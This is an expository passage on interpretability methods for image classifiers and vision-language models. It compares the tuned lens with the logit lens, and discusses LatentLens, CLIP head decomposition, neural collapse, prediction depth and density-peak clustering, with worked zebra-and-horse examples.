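Belrose and colleagues describe the tuned lens, together with the output matrix, as a probe. Unlike the probes of Alain and Bengio, it is trained to match the network's own output rather than the true labels. For a picture like the impala that ViT-B/32 classifies as an ibex, a probe trained on the true labels learns to predict "impala", while a tuned lens learns to predict "ibex". The tuned lens therefore has the better target for locating where the network arrives at its own answer, including when that answer is wrong.

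Belrose and colleagues argue that this target does not reward the lens for learning information that the model has not learned. But a lens can still predict the network's output from features that the later blocks don't use. If most zebra photographs show dry grass, a lens at block 3 could use the grass to predict that the network will output "zebra", even if the later blocks respond only to stripes. A probe trained on labels has the same weakness.

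The tuned lens learns a matrix A that is applied to a hidden state before the model's own output matrix E. In a language model with 768 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, A has about 590,000 weights, while a new output matrix would have 38 million. In a Base vision transformer with 1,000 classes, a new output matrix would have only 768,000, so the tuned lens loses most of this advantage. With only ten classes, E · A can equal any 10 × 768 matrix, provided no row of E is a linear combination of the others. Apart from the normalisation, the tuned lens can then match any linear probe, and the two methods differ only in their training target. The tuned lens should therefore be checked for memorisation in the same way as probes.

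Like projection, the tuned lens can only score classes that have a row in E. It also cannot account for later nonlinear processing. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) warns that an attention head scores low, with or without the correction, if its output points to the answer only after a later MLP transforms it.

A tuned lens's training target can also hide intermediate steps. Suppose a network ranks horse first for every zebra at block 6 and switches to zebra when a later block uses the stripes. Direct projection at block 6 gives "horse". A tuned lens may detect the stripes in the same hidden state and output "zebra", because that is the network's final output for such pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues in which the tuned lens skipped more of the intermediate computation than the logit lens.

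At the earliest layers, the two lenses can give opposite impressions of the same hidden states. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the tuned lens favoured very common words at these layers, while the logit lens mostly ranked words from outside the 1,000 most common first. The logit-lens result means little, because nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside the top 1,000. The tuned-lens result is also hard to interpret, because if a hidden state held no information about the next word, the best a tuned lens could do would be to output the model's average probabilities, which favour common words. The paper checked whether the lens's training had biased the result and concluded that the common words reflect what the early layers contain. That may be right, but those layers could still contain very little information about the next word.

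The tuned lens matches the final output more closely than the logit lens, but it can be a worse guide to where to steer a model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose where in the language model Gemma-2-2B to add a vector that pushes it towards a particular answer. The logit lens led to the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of task, and the tuned lens for only one. On analogies, the logit lens led to layer 24, the best of all 26, while the tuned lens led to layer 21, where the vector had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24. The paper attributes this to the model's own output step acting on the added vector without any learned correction.

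### A correction that made image tokens harder to read

Belrose and colleagues expected the tuned lens to work on other kinds of data but tested it only on language models. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tried it on vision-language models, which pass image tokens from a vision network through a small trained connector into a language model that processes them like words. Krojer and colleagues trained a tuned lens for each layer on about 1.15 million image tokens from 2,000 pictures.

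To score the lenses, they had GPT-5 look at the five top-ranked words for an image token and decide whether any of them fitted the patch or the rest of the picture. Its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. The table shows the percentage of image tokens with at least one fitting word, averaged over layers. The last column is for *LatentLens*, their own method:

| Language model and vision network | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
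|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The correction helped one model slightly and made the other three worse. With OLMo and CLIP, it improved the early layers as intended, but the share of readable tokens in layers 24 to 31 fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. The share fell even though every lens started identical to the logit lens and training penalised large departures from it.

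The training target is a likely cause. These models were trained to write captions, with a loss computed only on the caption's words, so the final output at an image token did not have to describe the picture. A lens that reproduces this output accurately can lose descriptive words that the uncorrected state at layer 24 would have given. The tuned lens may therefore have met its training objective and still made the tokens less readable.

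The image tokens of a vision transformer raise the same problem. If the network classifies from [CLS], a researcher has to choose whether to train the lens for an image token to match the network's answer or the projection of that token's own final state. The first option trains the lens to predict the image's class from a single patch, and the second trains it to reproduce the projection of a state that the network never uses.

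LatentLens interprets image tokens without the output matrix. It runs about three million short image descriptions through the language model, stores hidden states from several layers, and finds the stored states most similar to an image token. On a patch showing the printed word "couch", it returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. Across 15 vision-language models, LatentLens found fitting words for 68% of image tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Most tokens that looked meaningless under projection evidently held information about the image in another form.

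Chance accounts for little of LatentLens's advantage, although its stored descriptions are all about visible things and may fit many pictures by chance. After only 100 steps of training the connector, LatentLens scored about 12% on OLMo with CLIP, compared with about 71% at the end of the same run. The stored states most similar to the image tokens entering the language model usually came from its middle layers, often 8 or 16. This is another kind of drift, since a token at the first layer can resemble text from much deeper in the model. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the model uses what LatentLens finds.

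### Networks without a usable class matrix

In the earlier stages of a convolutional network, the hidden states are the wrong size for E. A tuned lens could convert them with a rectangular A, but it would lose its size advantage over a linear probe. In a middle layer of ResNet-50, A would need about 2.1 million weights to map the 1,024 pooled values to the 2,048 inputs of E. A linear probe for 1,000 classes on the same layer needs about half as many.

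Other networks have no class matrix. DINOv2 learns from unlabeled images, so a researcher has to train a classifier to get class scores from it, and the resulting prototypes depend on the labels the researcher chooses. Vilas and colleagues studied only transformers trained to classify and left models with other kinds of output to future work.

CLIP, which is trained on pictures paired with captions, uses text vectors in place of the rows of E. It has a vision network and a text network, trained so that the vectors for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. To classify a picture, a user turns each class name into a phrase such as "An image of a zebra", computes its text vector, and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The user can add a class by writing another phrase.

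Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used text vectors to interpret what each layer adds to the picture's vector:

picture vector = P · (starting vector + attention outputs + MLP outputs)

Here P is a learned matrix that maps the final [CLS] state into the space shared with text. They projected each layer's output separately, as in direct logit attribution. Drift is less of a problem for this method, because a layer's direct contribution stays in the sum until the end.

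Most of the direct contribution to the image's vector came from the last four attention layers. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over ImageNet, accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 3.2 points in three sizes of CLIP. Doing the same to all attention layers before the last four also made little difference. But the late attention layers still received normal image tokens, which the earlier layers and MLPs had helped to build, so the test doesn't justify their conclusion that the late layers primarily construct the image's vector. They list such indirect effects as a limitation.

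They then looked for phrases that describe what each attention head in the last four layers contributes. From 3,498 candidate sentences, their algorithm picks the one whose text vector accounts for the most variation in a head's output, removes that direction, and repeats. With sixty sentences per head, the ViT-L version of CLIP kept 72.77% accuracy, compared with 75.25% for the intact network. Some heads had a clear theme, such as colours, counting or places, but others did not.

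The themes could predict the effect of an intervention. CLIP makes more mistakes on pictures of land and water birds when the background does not match the bird. Replacing the contributions of the location heads with their averages raised ViT-L's accuracy on the worst group of pictures from 47.7% to 72.9%. Part of this gain may have little to do with location, since doing the same to the best of five random sets of ten heads raised accuracy to 57.7%. In the largest model, replacing the location heads' contributions raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

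A 2025 review by Lin, Basu and colleagues, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, groups this work with a 2024 study by Balasubramanian and colleagues that also breaks down an image's representation by layer, attention head and token. Krojer and colleagues also use text as a reference, and their result of 77.4% for LLaMA3 with DINOv2 shows that text can describe tokens from a vision network that never trained on text. However, those tokens had first passed through a connector trained on captions, so the words describe what the language model receives from the connector. A classifier attached directly to DINOv2 might rely on something else.

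## Measuring class clusters without training a classifier

Even if a network has no usable class matrix, a researcher can still compare its hidden states with one another. If a layer groups pictures by class, the hidden states of zebras should lie close together and far from those of horses. Neither a successful linear probe nor a successful class projection guarantees this. Suppose five zebra pictures and five horse pictures have these hidden states:

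- zebras: (−6, 1), (−3, 1), (0, 1), (3, 1), (6, 1)
- horses: (−3, −1), (0, −1), (3, −1), (6, −1), (9, −1)

The classes form two long parallel rows, one shifted sideways. A straight line between the rows separates them perfectly, and so does an output matrix with weights (0, 1) for zebra and (0, −1) for horse. But the zebra average is at (0, 1) and the horse average is at (3, −1), and four of the ten pictures are closer to the wrong average. The zebra at (3, 1), for example, is 3 away from the zebra average and only 2 away from the horse average.

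### Nearest class means and neural collapse

The *nearest class mean* rule assigns a picture to the class whose average hidden state is closest. The researcher needs labels to compute the averages but doesn't have to fit any weights. If μ_c is the mean of class c, the squared distance from a hidden state h is

|h − μ_c|² = |h|² − 2 μ_c · h + |μ_c|²

Since |h|² is the same for every class, the closest mean is the one with the largest value of μ_c · h − |μ_c|²/2. This is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the rule is a linear classifier. If it works well at some layer, the best linear probe there must do at least as well. The example of the two rows of zebras and horses shows that a linear probe can also work well where the closest-mean rule does not.

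A related measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. With classes of equal size, the average squared distance from the overall mean splits into two parts:

total spread = within-class spread + between-class spread

The within-class part measures how far pictures lie from their own class mean, and the between-class part measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean. In the example, the two parts are 18 and 3.25, so 85% of the spread is within classes.

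Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured such quantities in three families of convolutional network on seven image datasets. They kept training the networks long after these had learned to classify practically all their training pictures correctly. In the last hidden state, four changes then tended to occur together, which they call *neural collapse*:

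- The hidden states of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With three classes, the angle between any two is 120 degrees.
- Each row of the output matrix comes to point the same way as the mean of its class.
- The network's answers come to match the nearest class mean rule.

The third change means that a class prototype can end up parallel to an average of image representations, even though it was not computed as one. In a fully collapsed network, linear readability, alignment and clustering therefore occur together at the last layer, but this result does not extend to earlier layers.

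Collapse on training pictures also doesn't necessarily carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it failed to do so for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and describes several settings in which more collapse went with worse test performance. Papyan and colleagues found that the extra training raised test accuracy for 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset but lowered it for two of the three ImageNet networks. Anyone who reports clusters should therefore state whether the network had trained on the pictures used to measure them.

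### Collapse before the last layer

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, looked for the same pattern in earlier layers. They tested fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on four datasets of small images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They counted a layer as collapsed if the spread within classes was less than about 20% of the total spread. In networks whose final layer collapsed, all layers from some earlier depth onwards had also collapsed, and the nearest class mean rule at that depth was as accurate as the whole network. They chose the 20% threshold by looking at their results, and a different threshold could change which layer counts as the first collapsed one.

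Collapse can be partial, and it often begins well before the last layer. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) reports some collapse in most intermediate layers, typically more in deeper ones. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), even the deepest hidden states usually do not collapse completely.

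A layer can also fail the 20% test even when the nearest class mean rule classifies every picture correctly. If the two rows of zebras and horses were directly opposite each other, all ten pictures would be closest to the mean of their own class, yet 95% of the spread would be within classes. The measure that Papyan and colleagues used would give zero here, because it counts only the spread along directions in which the class means differ.

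Rangamani and colleagues also compared the class means at each layer with the weights that process them next. In collapsed layers, the directions that separate the class means largely matched those that the weights amplify most. The match was weaker inside the blocks of residual networks than just before a residual connection. Such a match comes closer than a probe score to showing that the network uses the class differences, because it involves the network's own next step, though a later layer could still discard what this step amplifies.

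*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* reports a similar simplification below the last layer in networks that predict quantities instead of classes.

### When a picture's neighbours settle on the final answer

Averages describe a whole class, but the question of where a network decides is usually about a single picture. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, define a *prediction depth* for each picture as follows:

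1. Save the hidden states of the training pictures at a series of depths, including the input and the final probabilities.
2. At each depth, find the 30 training pictures whose hidden states are closest to that of the picture in question, and let their labels vote.
3. Find the earliest depth from which every vote agrees with the network's final answer.

This is the same rule as for stabilization depth, but it uses neighbours' votes instead of projected scores. Votes have the advantage of working for hidden states of any width, including those of early convolutional layers.

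Baldock and colleagues considered linear probes but chose neighbour votes instead. In a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, a linear probe could separate the entire training set after the first convolution, while neighbour votes were less accurate until the classes had formed clusters. Cover's count may explain the probe's success. After the first convolution, a standard VGG16 holds 65,536 numbers per picture, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so a linear probe could probably have fitted random labels too. A neighbour vote has no weights to fit, so it cannot memorise labels this way.

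They trained a ResNet18, a VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers on four datasets of small images. The networks were more likely to classify an image correctly if its prediction depth was low. Images with a low prediction depth also tended to have a larger gap between their two highest final logits. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction depth and the logarithm of this gap was −0.70.

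The neighbours' vote in an earlier layer can favour a different class from the one the network finally predicts. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels, which a VGG16 then learned. In the hidden layers, the votes for these pictures first moved towards the original class and only later towards the random label.

Baldock and colleagues also picked 100 CIFAR-10 pictures for which the vote at layer 4 of ResNet18 was right 98% of the time, compared with 25% for the full network. Much of this gap comes from how they chose the pictures. Each had a low prediction depth when it was in the training set, so early votes already matched its label, and a high prediction depth when it was left out, so some late votes disagreed with the final answer. This selection favours pictures for which the early votes are right and the final answer is wrong. They do not claim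 that stopping early would improve accuracy in general.

### Finding clusters without labels

Nearest class means and neighbour votes both start from known classes. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, instead look for clusters first and compare them with the classes afterwards. Their method, *density-peak clustering*, treats the hidden states at one layer as a landscape whose height is the density of pictures:

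1. Estimate the density around each picture from the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbour. A short distance means a high density.
2. Mark a picture as a peak if it is denser than all its k neighbours and is not itself among the neighbours of a denser picture.
3. Put every other picture in the same cluster as its nearest denser neighbour.
4. Find the densest point on the border between two clusters, called the saddle. If a peak is not clearly denser than the saddle, merge the two clusters.

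The density in step 1 is

ρ = k / (N ω r^d)

where N is the number of pictures, d is the number of dimensions that the hidden states effectively fill, and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A layer may hold around 100,000 numbers per picture, but d is typically between 10 and 100. How strict step 4 is depends on a chosen confidence level Z.

Doimo and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet152, using 90,000 ImageNet pictures from 300 classes. At the input, they found two main clusters, which roughly separated light pictures from dark ones. By layer 34 there was only one cluster. Two large clusters appeared at layer 97, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of objects, and at layer 142 these still held 97% of the pictures. The two clusters then split, first into groups such as insects, birds and ships, and finally into single classes.

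The *adjusted Rand index* measures how well clusters match classes by comparing, for each pair of pictures, whether the two groupings put them together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. For the 300 classes, it rose from 0 at layer 142 to 0.55 at the end. For the split into animals and objects, it reached 0.22 and then fell to 0. The index also drops when a correct cluster breaks into many smaller ones, so the network may still have distinguished animals from objects.

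The share of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class rose just as abruptly, from 0.10 to 0.72 between layers 142 and 151. Doimo and colleagues compare this jump to *nucleation*, the sudden formation of droplets or crystals.

However, a gradual change in the hidden states could also look sudden by this measure. In the earlier example, the zebras and horses form two rows directly opposite each other, with neighbouring pictures in each row 3 apart. Every picture's nearest neighbour is in the other class while the gap between the rows is less than 3, and in the same class once the gap exceeds 3. If a network widened the gap by the same small amount at every layer, the nearest neighbours would still all switch at once.

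### Clusters and linear probes on the same networks

The doctoral thesis of Doimo (2025), *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (dated November 2022 but put online only in 2025), compares density-peak clustering with linear probes. Doimo trained probes for ResNet152 and for the [CLS] token of a 24-block vision transformer, using 75,000 of the 90,000 pictures for training and the other 15,000 for testing. One set of probes predicted the 300 classes, and another predicted only whether a picture showed an animal or an object.

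| Network | Labels | Probe accuracy levels off | Clusters begin to match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | animals/objects | around layer 124 | at about the same depth |
| ResNet152 | 300 classes | after layer 151 | after layer 142 |
| Vision transformer | animals/objects | around block 11 | around block 7 |
| Vision transformer | 300 classes | around block 18 | around block 13 |

(For the transformer, one passage of the thesis seems to give blocks 7 and 13 in the opposite order, but its detailed description of the clusters supports the order shown here.)

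In ResNet152, probe accuracy rose almost linearly with depth, while clusters for the 300 classes appeared only in the last layers. A probe can use any consistent difference between classes, even one much smaller than the differences within them, whereas density-peak clustering finds classes only if sparsely populated regions separate them.

Clustering can also reveal differences between layers that do not appear in probe accuracy. After layer 124, probes that separate animals from objects are about equally accurate at every layer, but the images form two large clusters at layer 142 and hundreds of small ones at the end of the network. Doimo argues that probe accuracy alone could not identify the layer where the broad distinction is clearest and the finer classes have not yet split off.

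In the vision transformer, clusters formed earlier and more gradually. After block 7, two clusters of 7,000 and 11,000 pictures were 80% and 90% animals, but another 40,000 pictures remained in one mixed cluster. Between blocks 13 and 18, more than 150 clusters held 16% of the pictures, and many of them matched single classes. The last layer had about 605 clusters, roughly twice the number of classes, so its index was only about 0.55 even though the most common class often made up almost 90% of a cluster's pictures.

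The table does not show that clusters become clear before classes become readable in the transformer, because one column gives the depth where a curve stops rising and the other gives the depth where a curve starts rising. A fairer comparison would use the same point on both curves, such as half the final value. All the pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks may group them more tightly than they would new pictures.

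### What the choice of distance can hide

All these measures use ordinary straight-line distance, but they differ in what else they need:

| Measure | What labels are for | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean and spread | computing the class means | limit for calling a layer collapsed |
| Prediction depth | neighbours' votes | number of neighbours, depths to compare |
| Density-peak clustering | checking the finished clusters | number of neighbours, confidence level Z |

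Baldock and colleagues found that votes by 3, 10 or 30 neighbours gave similar accuracies in VGG16. The number of density peaks is more sensitive to the number of neighbours. Doimo found four peaks among the input pictures with 30 neighbours, but 49, most of them tiny, with a method that chooses the number of neighbours separately for each picture. An untrained ResNet152 also had 50 to 100 peaks in most of the layers tested, so a count of clusters isn't evidence of learned classes unless it is compared with the count in an untrained network.

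Nearest neighbours can also be uninformative in layers with many effective dimensions. At layer 34 of ResNet152, one picture was among the 30 nearest neighbours for 75,663 of the 90,000 pictures. The most common neighbours at that layer were mostly simple patterns on plain backgrounds.

Distances also depend on the scale of each number in the hidden state, which can change without affecting the network's answers. Suppose a layer divides the first number in the zebra and horse example by 10, and the next layer multiplies its weights for that number by 10. The answers stay the same, but the rows are now so short that the pictures form clusters. All ten are closest to their own class mean and have a nearest neighbour of their own class. The best linear probe would separate the classes perfectly in both versions.

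Class groupings can form even in a network that does not classify. Doimo examined Image GPT, which learns to generate images without labels, and found that 35% of an image's nearest neighbours around layer 20 belonged to its own class, compared with about 0.3% by chance. This share fell to zero by the end of the network. These groupings cannot mark a classification decision, because the network has no output classes.

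A researcher could test whether the difference between two clusters affects later layers by adding the difference between their means, μ_horse − μ_zebra, to the [CLS] state of a zebra picture and running the remaining blocks. If the classifier's answer changes to "horse", adding that difference at that depth can change the answer, whether or not the two classes form separate clusters there.
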